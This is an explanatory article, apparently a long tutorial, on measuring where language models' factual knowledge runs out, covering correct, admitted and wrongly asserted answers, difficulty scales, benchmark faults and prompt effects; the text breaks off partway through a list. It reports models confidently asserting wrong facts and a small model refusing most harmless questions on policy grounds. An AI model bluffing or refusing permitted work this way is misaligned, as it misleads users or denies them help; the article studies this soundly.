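# Measuring where a language model stops knowing: curves of correct, admitted and wrongly asserted answers

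## What the curves measure

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. In the process, it learns more facts about famous subjects than about obscure ones. Researchers can look for the limit of that knowledge by asking factual questions of increasing difficulty and counting each kind of reply at each level.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) includes questions about the most populous city within 27 km of Toronto, within 98 km of Altea, a town on the Spanish coast, and within 39 km of Akil, a place most readers will never have heard of. The task barely changes from one question to the next, but the facts needed to answer it appear less and less often in ordinary text.

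A model asked to name a city may give the right one, say that it does not know (an admission), or give another city with no hint that the answer could be wrong (a wrong assertion). *Why language models hallucinate* includes an example of wrong assertion, in which an open-source model was asked for the birthday of the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai and told to reply only if it knew. On three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because the true date is in autumn.

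With enough questions at each level of difficulty, we can measure what share of the replies falls into each of the three kinds. The shares add up to 100% at every level, and plotting each one against difficulty gives a curve.

### What one accuracy score leaves out

Most tests of factual knowledge report only the share of correct answers. They don't separate admissions of not knowing from wrong assertions, although a reader can act safely on an admission and not on a wrong assertion. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, separates them by having a second language model grade each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article that shares its title with the paper above, gives results for two small models, o4-mini and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini. The system card for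 OpenAI's *GPT-5* is the source for the succession. The last two rows below are calculated from the others.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No specific answer | 1% | 52% |
| Accuracy when attempted | 24% | 46% |
| Conditional wrong rate | 99% | 33% |

On accuracy alone the older model wins by two points. But when o4-mini did not have the right answer it asserted a wrong one 99 times in 100, and its successor did so 33 times in 100. This ratio, wrong assertions divided by wrong assertions plus admissions, is the conditional wrong rate. (OpenAI's category is "no specific answer", a little wider than an outright admission, so the figures are approximate.)

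Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much the two models know. The newer one left 52% of the questions unanswered, and it would presumably have got some of those right if forced to guess. Its 22% accuracy depends on both what it knows and how willing it is to answer, and we can't separate the two from that figure alone.

### Threshold, slope and the one-parameter model

Psychologists who study perception have long worked with data of this shape. They play a listener tones of varying loudness and ask each time whether there was a sound. The listener almost never reports the faintest tones and almost always reports the loud ones. In between, the share of tones reported rises along an S-shaped curve called the psychometric function. Its threshold is the loudness at which the share reaches a chosen level, commonly one half, and its slope measures how abruptly the listener goes from missing tones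 to hearing them. For a language model, difficulty takes the place of loudness, and the share of correct answers falls as difficulty increases.

Educational testing arrived at nearly the same curve by another road. Item response theory places questions and respondents on one scale and predicts each reply from their positions. Its simplest version, often named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, is

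$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty}))}$$

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, 88% at two units and 95% at three. When ability is two units below difficulty, the chance is 12%. Fuller versions add parameters for lucky guesses and for slips on easy questions, so that the curve can level off before it reaches 0 or 1.

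The formula yields two curves, depending on what one holds fixed, and they are easy to confuse. If the question is fixed, the curve shows how performance on it changes with the respondent's ability. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) fitted curves of this kind. The benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, and for each tier Li modelled accuracy as an S-shaped function of the model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). On the third tier, accuracy runs from near zero for models with less than a billion parameters to 97% for the largest models whose parameters are public. The midpoint of such a curve is the size at which models tend to acquire facts of a certain obscurity. It does not show where any particular model's knowledge runs out.

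To measure where a model stops knowing, one has to fix the model and vary the questions. Li's data also contain this curve. A single model's accuracy falls in rough steps across the seven tiers, from the most familiar facts to the most obscure, and the curve's midpoint is a level of difficulty.

The distinction between the two curves can matter for real models, even though the one-parameter formula makes them mirror images with identical slopes. A model with patchy knowledge will miss some familiar facts and get some very obscure ones right, so its own curve will slope gently even if every question cleanly separates large models from small ones. The one-parameter formula cannot represent this because it gives every model the same slope.

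### Why a model has two boundaries

Separating what a model knows from its willingness to answer requires asking questions in two ways. In the first, the model must answer every question. The share it gets right at difficulty *d* is the forced-answer curve, or knowledge curve, K(*d*). In the second, the model may say that it does not know. The share of questions it still answers is the attempt curve, A(*d*), and the rest are admissions. The share of attempted questions it gets right is its accuracy when attempted, C(*d*). The share of correct answers is therefore A × C, the share of wrong assertions is A × (1 − C), and the share of admissions is 1 − A.

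The knowledge midpoint is the difficulty at which K(*d*) falls to one half, and the admission midpoint is the difficulty at which A(*d*) does. The two can differ because what a model can recall depends mostly on which facts its training stored, while whether it declines depends on something more like a cut-off. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on models that decline to answer, describes the decision as a set of thresholds. The system should decline if the question is unanswerable, if its confidence in the answer is too low, or if answering would conflict with human values. Only the confidence threshold concerns admissions. A model that declines on grounds of safety has given a policy refusal, which is no evidence about what it knows. A developer can raise or lower the confidence threshold through further training, or a user can do so through instructions,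 without adding or removing any of the facts the model has stored.

In an invented example, both curves follow the one-parameter formula, with the knowledge midpoint at difficulty 0 and the admission midpoint at 2. Because of this gap, the model keeps answering well after its knowledge has mostly run out, and wrong assertions are most common between the two midpoints. At difficulty 1 it could answer 27% of questions correctly, but it attempts 73%. Even if it attempts every question it knows, it answers 46% of all questions wrongly. On the same assumption, the figure is about 10% at difficulty −2, where the model knows nearly everything, and 22% at difficulty 3, where it admits ignorance on most questions.

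If the admission midpoint lies on the easy side of the knowledge midpoint, the model instead withholds answers it would have got right. For example, if the admission midpoint is at −2 and the knowledge midpoint is unchanged, the model could correctly answer 73% of questions at difficulty −1 but attempts only 27%. It therefore withholds a correct answer on at least 46% of the questions.

Calibration means agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Its confidence may show in words, in a stated probability or simply in its willingness to answer. On the curves, a well-calibrated model begins to decline to answer where its knowledge begins to fail. Matching midpoints are a good sign of calibration but don't prove it. At a difficulty where K and A are both one half, the model might answer exactly the questions it knows and admit ignorance on the rest. It might also decline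 at random, in which case a quarter of all its replies are wrong assertions, and half of its admissions cover questions it could have answered. The two curves are identical in these cases, but accuracy when attempted is 100% in the first and 50% in the second.

### The first curves, from 2024

Zhou and colleagues did the most to establish the practice of plotting all three outcomes against difficulty, in a study published in *Nature*. They tested 32 models, of which ten were from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from the BLOOM family, built by the open research collaboration BigScience. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text. Others, which the researchers called "shaped-up", had been trained further to follow instructions, often using human ratings of their answers. In three LLaMA pairs and six BLOOM pairs, a raw and a shaped-up model shared the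 same original training, so the researchers could separate the effect of the further training from that of size.

The five sets of tasks were additions, anagrams, the questions about cities, multiple-choice science questions, and exercises in reformatting or editing text. For each set the researchers chose a measurable stand-in for difficulty, such as the number of letters in an anagram or how little known a city is. For science they used existing human judgements. They surveyed people about how hard the tasks seemed, and used the replies to convert every measure to the percentage of people expected to fail. Each model got every question in 15 wordings, with no standing instructions. This produced about 4.2 million answers, which the researchers sorted with simple pattern-matching rules into correct, incorrect and avoidant. They then ranked the questions by difficulty, divided the ranking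 into 30 equal bins and plotted the share of each type of answer in each bin.

For nearly every model and task, correct answers became rarer as difficulty rose, so human judgements of difficulty predict where models fail. But models were unreliable even on easy questions, except for GPT-4, which was almost perfect on easy science questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct on the easiest questions, after a deduction for lucky guesses in the science set. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

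Shaped-up models gave more correct answers than raw ones, but also many more incorrect ones, because they seldom avoided a question. In GPT-4 avoidance almost disappeared. The conditional wrong rate, which the study calls "ultracrepidarianism", is the incorrect share of all replies that were not correct, and it rose steeply with model size. Avoidance did not generally increase as the questions got harder, though a few models showed a weak tendency of that sort on a few tasks, including the last three GPT models on the city questions. In the terms used above, the attempt curve was close to flat while the knowledge curve fell, and some of these models had no admission midpoint anywhere on the scale.

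The errors also changed in character. Raw models often produced text that nobody could take for an answer, whereas shaped-up models gave plausible wrong answers. In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' outputs were correct. People missed few enough errors for the researchers to call the region safe only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. The news site Futurism put the rate of misjudgement at 10 to 40 percent.

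"Avoidant" in this study covers any reply that is not an answer: admissions of ignorance, refusals on ethical grounds, and stray text that wandered off the question. Most of the raw models' avoidance was stray text, and they rarely admitted ignorance, so the fall in avoidance after instruction training does not show that training removed a habit of admitting it. The study found some movement towards real admissions in the instruction-trained models, but it was inconsistent and far too small to offset the overall drop in avoidance. When faced with questions beyond them, these models still mostly asserted something.

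City questions crowd the hard end of the difficulty scale, which matters when reading a midpoint from it. The people surveyed expected to fail at nearly all of these questions, and most were not experts, a limitation raised both in the paper and by an outside commentator for Science Media Centre Spain. The Toronto question scores 91.66, Altea 92.64 and Akil 99.87. Dividing the ranked questions into equal bins spreads them out, but equal steps along the axis then no longer represent equal steps in difficulty, so a curve's slope doesn't directly show how quickly answers change with difficulty. Only the city questions and part of the science set test factual recall to any great extent, while other questions, such as adding two long numbers, test different skills.

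Zhou and colleagues never forced models to answer, so they did not measure K(*d*) directly. This hardly matters for GPT-4, because it attempts nearly every question and its curve of correct answers is therefore close to its knowledge curve. The two curves differ more for a model that often declines to answer.

The study's models date from 2020 to 2023, so its results are best read as history. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same behaviour from slightly later systems, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they call these anecdotal. Some later models behave quite differently. gpt-5-thinking-mini left half of SimpleQA unanswered, and Li found that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 declined far more often than earlier Opus releases.

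## Choosing the questions and a scale of difficulty

Obscurity has no unit, so researchers who want to plot a model's answers against difficulty have to build a scale first. They have based such scales on human judgements, page views, citation counts, other models' results and written rubrics. The meaning of a curve's midpoint depends on the scale, which researchers have to fix before they read the tested model's answers.

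The easiest scale to make breaks this rule. It rates each question by how often the model being tested gets it wrong in 20 attempts. When a model's success rate is plotted against its own failure rate, the curve is always the same straight line with its midpoint at one half, however much the model knows. The scale is still useful for one narrow purpose, which is checking whether a model admits not knowing on the questions it tends to fail. Even then, the difficulty ratings and the curve have to come from separate runs. A model with an even chance of answering a question correctly will, by luck, get it right at least 14 times out of 20 in about 6% of cases. If a researcher rates that question as easy, the success rate will fall back towards half on the next run, and the researcher may mistake the fall for a real effect.

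Human ratings of difficulty don't depend on any model, so they become circular only if the raters see models' answers first. Using them assumes that questions people find hard are also hard for models. That held up fairly well in the 2024 *Nature* study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, but the ratings couldn't separate the hardest city questions, because someone who has heard of neither of two towns can't say which is more obscure. The limit of current models' knowledge lies far beyond the point where ordinary raters can tell which questions are harder.

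### Fame as a stand-in for difficulty

Public counts, such as Wikipedia page views, the number of languages with a Wikipedia article on a subject, and a researcher's citations, can still rank subjects that are too obscure for the average person to recognise. Using them to measure difficulty assumes that facts about well-known things appear more often in training text. The counts do not depend on a model's answers, but choosing between them becomes circular if researchers try several, keep the one that best predicts the results of the models under test, and then present the resulting curve as a discovery.

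Li checked several such counts against the results of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (IKP). For each of the benchmark's 345 questions about computer scientists, Li calculated the share of 140 models that recognised the person. That share has a rank correlation of 0.58 with the person's citations, where 1 would be a perfect match. Citations and the h-index, another citation measure, together explain only about 35% of the variation in recognition. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations had a recognition rate above 15%, so a very low count predicts low recognition much better than a high count predicts high recognition. Researchers with 10,000 citations or more averaged 59%, while every model recognised Tri Dao, who has about 3,000 but is known for FlashAttention, a widely used technique for running language models faster.

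Another 557 questions come from Wikidata, a free database of facts linked to Wikipedia. For these, the number of Wikipedia language editions covering the subject correlates with recognition at 0.50. Li also had English Wikipedia page views for 78 of them, and these views correlate with recognition at 0.77. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different sets of questions, but when Li put both counts into a single regression, language editions added essentially nothing beyond page views. This is probably because page views track how much people write about a subject in English, the language most models mainly learn from. The page-view data cover only 78 questions, so the comparison is worth repeating.

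Both counts measure the fame of a subject, whereas a question asks for one fact about it. Thousands of texts mention a famous bridge without giving the year it opened. Li split the questions by how many language editions cover the subject, and compared questions that ask for a name with questions that ask for a year:

| Language editions | Recognition, name questions | Recognition, year questions |
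|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

Results for names keep improving as fame increases, but results for years stop improving and are slightly worse in the top fame group than in the middle one, though the top group has only 39 questions in total.

Two questions about founding years can also differ greatly in difficulty, even when they have the same wording and equally famous subjects. After allowing for language editions, Li found that models do about 20 percentage points better than expected on the founding years of journals and 31 points worse on those of towns and other places. Every bibliography that cites a journal article names the journal and gives a date, whereas a town's founding date often appears in one section of one encyclopedia page.

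The kind of fact also affects how often models answer wrongly. Wrong answers made up 37–47% of replies to founding-year questions and under 1% of replies about capitals. A year is easy to make up because any year from the right era looks plausible. Some of the gap must come from difficulty, though. The capital in Li's sample questions is Oslo, in the easiest tier, and capitals aren't among the kinds of fact listed for the three hardest tiers. If a benchmark asks for more founding years in its harder tiers, wrong assertions will rise with difficulty partly because of the kind of fact it asks for. Before an audit, every Wikidata question in IKP's two hardest tiers asked for a founding year.

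### Letting other models set the scale

IKP sorts its questions by which of six "landmark" models can answer them. From weakest to strongest, these are Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 235B, all from the Chinese company Alibaba, then Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot, another Chinese company, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last number in a Qwen name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Tier 1 contains the questions that the weakest model can answer, and tier 7 contains those that none of the six can. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second does not. The founding year of Eliot, Maine (1810) is in tier 5, so Kimi K2.5 answered it correctly and Qwen 3 235B did not.

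Li had OpenAI's GPT-5 write 401 of the 1,400 questions. About 82% of its candidate questions landed in the two easiest tiers, however obscure Li asked them to be, because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. For the harder tiers, Li took subjects from Wikidata and from catalogues of computer science papers. Li used page views and citations to target a tier, then used the landmarks to determine the actual tier. The remaining 97 questions were hand-written or carried over from earlier versions. Li also removed questions whose answers can be worked out by rule, such as arithmetic on dates, since these test reasoning.

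Six models can get a question right or wrong in 64 combinations. In only seven of these does every model larger than a successful one also succeed. Li dropped the questions that fell into the other 57, about 15% of the candidates, reasoning that if a small model is right and a larger one wrong, the question is probably ambiguous. That is plausible for some of them, but a small model can also be right by luck, and a large one can have real gaps in its knowledge, which make its curve slope more gently. Because the filter removes evidence of these gaps along with the bad questions, a model's curve probably falls more steeply across IKP's tiers than it would on a random sample of facts.

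The scale becomes circular for the landmarks themselves. When Li assigned the tiers, each landmark had by definition answered every question in its own tier correctly and every question in the next tier wrongly. Its curve should drop from 100% to 0% in one step, whatever its knowledge is really like. In the published results the drop is softer, but still very steep:

| Landmark | Its own tier | Score there | Score one tier up |
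|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1 | 94% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | 97% | 31% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | 87% | 29% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 4 | 72% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 94% | 11% |

Kimi K2.5, a landmark, and Claude Fable 5, which is not one, score almost the same on tier 5, at 92% and 91%, but on tier 6 Kimi K2.5 gets 21% and Claude Fable 5 gets 60%. Claude Fable 5 may well know more, but some of that gap exists because questions were put into tier 6 when Kimi K2.5 missed them. On tier 7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, another landmark, scores 11%, less than half the 24% of the lighter Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash also does unusually well on tier 6, presumably because it shares much of its training with Gemini 3.1 Pro. For this reason Li leaves the whole Gemini 3 family out of the main estimates of model size. A landmark's knowledge midpoint can't be read off its curve,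 because the rule for assigning questions to tiers determines where that midpoint falls.

Qwen 3 235B missed 28% of the tier 4 questions, even though its own correct answers should have placed them there. The published score is for a version that reasons at length before answering, so the settings may have changed after the tiers were assigned, and even with fixed settings models don't always give the same answer twice. Either way, assigning tiers from one reply per landmark is noisy. All six landmarks missed a question about the computer scientist Ivan Beschastnikh, which put it in tier 7, but 64% of the 201 models in the study got it right. Li counts nine tier 7 questions that more than a quarter of the models answered correctly.

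The tiers also depend on which models serve as landmarks. Tier 3 includes both the year of the Battle of Hastings and the founding year of Hunan Normal University. If the rule was applied as described, Qwen 2.5 7B got the Hastings question wrong. Five of the six landmark models come from Chinese developers, and a set of American or European models might well have put those two questions several tiers apart.

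### Tier numbers are ranks

The first five landmarks have 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and about 1,000 billion parameters, so size increases by factors of roughly 15, 4, 7 and 4. Google has not disclosed the size of the sixth. The steps are therefore unequal even when measured by the size of the models that define them, and tier 7 has no upper boundary.

GPT-4o's share of correct answers falls from 56% on tier 5 to 25% on tier 6, and GPT-5.5's falls from 67% on tier 6 to 20% on tier 7. GPT-5.5's drop therefore comes one tier later, but the tier numbers don't show whether that is a bigger or smaller advance than the one from tier 2 to tier 3. We can say that a model's midpoint lies between tiers 5 and 6, but a midpoint of 5.2 or a slope per tier would suggest more precision than the data allow.

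The tiers also differ in the kinds of questions they contain. Of the 600 questions in the three hardest tiers, 259 are about computer scientists, while the two easiest tiers have none. These questions end by inviting the model to say if it doesn't know the person, which the sample questions of other kinds don't do. Admissions could therefore become more common from tier 3 upwards partly because the wording changes. A cleaner design would use the same mix of question types and the same wording in every tier.

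### Pooling the answers of many models

A single slip would matter less if difficulty were estimated from more models. Item response theory estimates each question's difficulty from all the models' results at once. AIMS's *IKP*, a page from a laboratory at Stanford University, already provides the results of 170 models on each of the 1,400 questions, but it counts refusals as wrong. If cautious models decline one question but guess at another and are sometimes right, the first will look harder even if they know both answers equally well. The difficulty estimates then partly reflect caution, which the attempt curve is meant to measure separately.

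Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object more broadly that such estimates depend heavily on which systems and benchmarks went into them. Some of this dependence is harmless, because in the one-parameter model adding a batch of stronger models can move the zero point without changing the distance between any two questions. It becomes a problem when the order of difficulty differs between the old and new batches, as it might for questions about Hunan and Hastings if one batch was trained mostly on Chinese text and the other mostly on English.

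Estimating difficulty from a pool of models becomes circular when the pool includes the tested model. One model among 170 has little effect on the estimates, but a dozen models from the same family with the same gaps in knowledge have more. Estimating the difficulties again without the tested model and its whole family, before drawing its curve, avoids this problem.

### Rating what a question demands

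Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed a scale that rates the difficulty of questions without having any model answer them. Their 2026 *Nature* study uses 18 written rubrics, each for a different demand that a question can make. The levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, and each level has a description and three example questions. Five rubrics cover knowledge of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences and of everyday customs. Most of the others cover abilities such as logical reasoning. A classic puzzle in which one child moves another's marble while the other child is away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

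Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues had GPT-4o apply every rubric to 16,108 questions from existing tests, which gave 289,944 ratings. They then took the results of 15 models on those questions and plotted each model's success against the level of each demand. They call each plot a subject characteristic curve, where the subject is the model. As in the knowledge curve, the model stays fixed and the questions vary. They reduce each curve to one ability score, and the 18 scores form the model's profile. If a model scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four demands, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model should fail because its score on the second demand is too low. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, they stress that a profile needs results from only one model, so adding other models to the study doesn't change it.

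The method assumes that the rubrics capture what makes a question hard and that GPT-4o applies them much as a careful person would. The preprint reports that GPT-4o's ratings agree well with human ones. The method becomes circular if the rater and the tested model are the same or closely related. A curve for GPT-4o drawn from its own ratings depends partly on what the model has learned about what is common or rare.

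The levels are probably too coarse to show where factual recall ends. The founding years of two small museums call for the same sort of knowledge and would presumably get the same rating, though one might appear on ten thousand web pages and the other on three. Rubrics are better at separating demands that a single difficulty score combines, such as recalling a rare fact and reasoning through several steps. They are also easy to reuse. *Scales++* (2025), a study of how to test models with fewer questions, again had GPT-4o rate questions on most of the same scales.

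### Faulty questions look like hard ones

If a benchmark's stored answer is wrong, models that answer correctly are marked wrong, and the question ends up among the hardest. Li found that after an audit of the Wikidata questions in the three hardest tiers, every question with a corrected answer moved from tier 7 to tier 5.

The audit compared those questions with Wikipedia and other web sources. Some of Wikidata's values were out of date, such as the headquarters of Roku, which had moved from Los Gatos to San Jose in 2019. Others were wrong, such as an entry that credited a Giacometti sculpture to the foundry that cast it. Some questions were ambiguous even though the stored answer was right. "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to a town in Connecticut or to a county of the same name, and about 12% of the questions in this group had a similarly ambiguous name. Sovereignty disputes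 were another source of error. For example, Wikidata lists a single country for a cay in the Spratly Islands that China, Vietnam and the Philippines all claim.

Wikidata's reliability depended heavily on the kind of fact. In about 120 checks on the web, it was right every time about where rivers end, about 95% of the time about founding years, half the time about screenwriters and a quarter of the time about company headquarters. Li corrected four answers, added a place or other detail to 64 questions and replaced 51. About 30% of the tier 7 candidates that Li reworded this way fell to tier 5, because much of what had looked like obscurity was confusion about which thing the question meant.

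Even after this, the first public version had many faults. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, flagged 131 of its 1,400 questions. Of these, 86 were about computer scientists whose names were shared by at least two researchers with 50 or more citations. They made up a quarter of all the questions about computer scientists. The other 45 were Wikidata questions whose subject shared its name with at least two other entries. Sturb and LawrenceC also found two wrong answers among the hand-written questions, including one that named the highest peak in Bangladesh based on a survey that later surveys had overturned. In reply, Li wrote that an AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days, with no review before release.

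Li then ran an automated check of the whole set, which flagged 89 questions: 59 about researchers with a namesake who has at least 100 citations, 29 with ambiguous Wikidata names, and one with a wrong answer. Removing them left the 1,311 questions used for all the scores in the revised paper, including those above. The two checks used different thresholds, so the drop from 131 to 89 doesn't mean 42 questions improved. Both mainly detect shared names and would miss a question like the one about when Oxford University was founded. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that there is evidence of teaching there in 1096, while the royal charter dates from 1248.

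Faulty stored answers can greatly inflate the conditional wrong rate, especially on easy questions. Suppose one stored answer in ten is wrong and the model never bluffs. At an easy level, where it knows 90% of the answers and admits ignorance of the rest, 9% of its replies are right but marked wrong. Its conditional wrong rate is then 47%, when it should be zero. At a hard level, where it knows 20%, the same fault rate gives only about 2%. An honest model would appear to bluff most where it knows most, so the easy questions need checking as carefully as the hard ones.

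### Leaked questions

Contamination usually means that a model saw the test answers during training. A test of stored facts needs a narrower definition, because models learn facts by seeing them in training. For such a test, contamination means that the question file itself got into the training text. A founding year that used to appear on two web pages then also appears in every copy of the benchmark, so it no longer represents other facts that were equally obscure. The effect would be largest on the hardest questions, where models have the most room to improve.

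One of the rubrics by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues addresses this problem by rating how unusual a question is, on the reasoning that a model is more likely to have memorised a common one. Li's paper is inconsistent about whether the IKP questions are secret. Its limitations section says they should remain private, but its introduction and conclusion announce their release. Sturb and LawrenceC worked from the released set, so it is safest to treat the questions as public. Li's answer to leaks is that the same procedure can produce a new set about different subjects in a few hours of computing. A new set would also help detect leaks, because a model that does much better on the old questions than on new ones from the same tier has probably been trained on the old ones.

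### Questions with no correct answer

Models can score on even the hardest real questions by guessing. SmolLM2-360M, which has only 362 million parameters, scores 13% on IKP's tier 3 and 18% on tier 7, where GPT-5.5 scores 20%. The small model can't know nearly as many obscure facts as GPT-5.5, so much of its score must come from guessing. Guesses can earn marks because some questions have few plausible answers, such as which country a mountain is in, and because Li gives half a mark for naming a researcher's field with no supporting detail.

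Questions about invented subjects rule out lucky guesses. If a museum does not exist, no founding year is correct, so the forced-answer curve is zero by construction. Any year the model gives is a wrong assertion, and the share of these questions it answers is its attempt rate when it knows nothing about the subject. IKP came close to including such questions by accident. Sixteen of the names in tier 7 turned out to belong to no computer scientist, and their catalogue profiles were those of people such as a chemist, a virologist and a radiologist. Li replaced them with real computer scientists, which makes sense for measuring knowledge, but they would have been worth keeping as a separate group for measuring admissions.

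An invented name must not belong to anyone or anything real, and it must look as ordinary as the real names in the hardest tier. Otherwise the model may decline only because the name is odd. Researchers also have to decide in advance how to classify a reply that the invented museum does not exist. They should report the results for invented names alongside the difficulty scale rather than as its last tier, because a model could learn to recognise made-up names and still make up answers about real museums it has no information on.

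## Asking the questions and classing the answers

The prompt and settings affect whether a model answers, and the grading rules affect what counts as an answer, so all three can change the attempt curve. Researchers should ask the forced-answer questions for K(*d*) and the optional ones for A(*d*) in separate conversations, with otherwise identical prompts.

### Settings that move the attempt curve

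Both runs must be closed-book, meaning the model answers without a search engine or documents. A model that can look up the founding year of Eliot, Maine, will answer questions far beyond what it has stored, so search shifts both curves towards the hard end of the scale. Li argued that providers were not adding search results, because no model got more than about 28% of tier 7 right. That evidence is indirect, whereas Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, explicitly switched off search, tools and conversation history in each request.

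They had less control over reasoning, the working text some models produce before an answer, so they rejected any reply for which the provider reported reasoning. Reasoning can move the curve in either direction. Li compared 30 pairs of models with reasoning on and off. Accuracy rose in 18 pairs, by as much as 17 points, and fell in others by as much as 11. Li suggests the drops were largely due to models declining to answer more often.

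Permission to say "I don't know" can be mild or forceful. Li's questions about researchers end with a mild version. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a factual test that rewards correct answers and penalises bad guesses, uses a stronger one. Its prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, includes the statement that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Some prompts go further and specify how many points the model will lose for an error. Stronger encouragement should lower the attempt curve and move the admission midpoint towards easier questions.

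Some of that movement may have little to do with uncertainty. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), three models answered true/false questions with and without "Unknown" as a third option. Adding it cut accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time, often on questions they had answered correctly without it. Random unrelated words in place of "Unknown" had a similar effect. On multiple-choice questions, the extra option changed little. This is a reason to tell the model in a sentence that it may say it doesn't know, and to let it reply in its own words instead of choosing from a list.

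Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable next word. At zero it always picks the most probable one, so a question it would answer 60% of the time at a higher temperature may get an answer every time. Across many questions, this makes the attempt curve steeper but leaves its midpoint roughly where it was. Li used temperature zero and ran each question once, although many providers don't guarantee identical replies even at that setting.

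In *AA-Omniscience*, ten repeat runs gave overall scores with a standard deviation below 0.005, but each score covered 6,000 questions. If the noise is independent from one question to the next, the standard deviation would be about five times as large for a single difficulty level with 200 questions. Repeating the same questions also does not show how the model would do on other questions of the same difficulty.

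### Four prompts in Know2Guess

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, tested nine open models of 0.25 to 24 billion parameters on questions in four zones. Zone A covers well-known facts and zone B less well-known ones. Zone C contains real questions with an added complication, such as a plausible wrong answer at the start. Zone D contains unanswerable questions, such as who painted a mural in the civic hall of an invented town, or which of two identical folders somebody moved. The test set has 867 questions in zones A–C and 213 in zone D.

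Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, a model from the French company Mistral, got 53% of zone A right, 29% of zone B and 47% of zone C, so the zones are not a difficulty scale. *Know2Guess* is more useful for what it shows about prompts.

Under the standard prompt, the model returns a decision, a confidence from 0 to 100, a short answer and a reason code. The decision must be one of three labels, which stand for answering, not knowing and refusing on policy grounds. A compact prompt asks for the same four lines in fewer words, and a third version puts markers around them. A fourth drops the labels and asks for a best guess. Three models received all four prompts. The table gives the share of replies that admitted ignorance, first in zone D and then in zones A–C, where every question has an answer.

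| Model | Standard | Compact | With markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11% / 0.1% | 73% / 6% | 28% / 2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81% / 33% | 47% / 12% | 69% / 36% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% / 12% | 0% / 0.5% | 94% / 69% |

Switching from the standard to the compact prompt makes Llama admit ignorance far more often and Qwen2.5-3B far less often. If a researcher used only one of these prompts, its wording would determine how the two models ranked. It's safer to fix several wordings in advance and report the admission midpoint for each.

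Llama-3-8B answered 35% of the questions in zones A–C correctly under the best-guess prompt, which required an answer, and 41% under the standard prompt, which let it decline. Having to answer shouldn't reduce the number of correct answers. The drop may come from a difference in output format, because the grader accepts only answers that, after minor tidying, exactly match one on an approved list. Asking for the same format in both runs would remove this complication.

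High admission rates in zone D are hard to interpret too. Qwen3-8B admitted ignorance on every question there, but also on 36% of the questions in zones A–C. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word and letter patterns in 120 questions. Given a zone D question and a real one from the test set, the classifier ranked the zone D question as more likely to be synthetic 98% of the time. A model could therefore decline zone D questions because of these patterns rather than a lack of knowledge.

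### A model that refused two-thirds of the questions

Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the policy label for 67.13% of the questions under the standard prompt, although they were harmless. None of the other eight models did so for more than 0.1%. The small model may have chosen from the list of labels without following the instruction to use that one only for genuine restrictions. It answered 29% of the questions in zones A–C correctly with the best-guess prompt, compared with 8% under the standard prompt, so we can infer little about its knowledge from the refusals.

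Mistaking these refusals for admissions would lower the model's measured attempt rate and conditional wrong rate. In the published counts for zones A–C, the model gave 148 answers, 77 of them wrong, along with 108 admissions and 611 policy refusals. Leaving out the refusals gives an attempt rate of 58% and a conditional wrong rate of 42%, while counting them as admissions gives 17% and 10%. In zone D, every reply that wasn't an admission was a policy refusal, so the same mistake would raise the model's score from 46% to 100%.

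### Li's two judges

Most replies don't come with a label, so a judge has to sort them. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li used the language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which classes replies to ordinary questions as correct, wrong or refusal. It can easily check an answer like "Oslo", but a model could easily guess a researcher's field, because the benchmark uses only 14 fields of computer science.

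Li therefore also asks for a paper, system, institution or co-author, and gives the judge a file on each researcher that lists these along with the places where the person publishes. A model that has never encountered Dan Schatzberg might guess "computer architecture" and be right. For full marks it also has to name something from his record, such as the system EbbRT or Boston University. The judge has four verdicts for these questions:

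- Strong: the right field and at least one matching detail.
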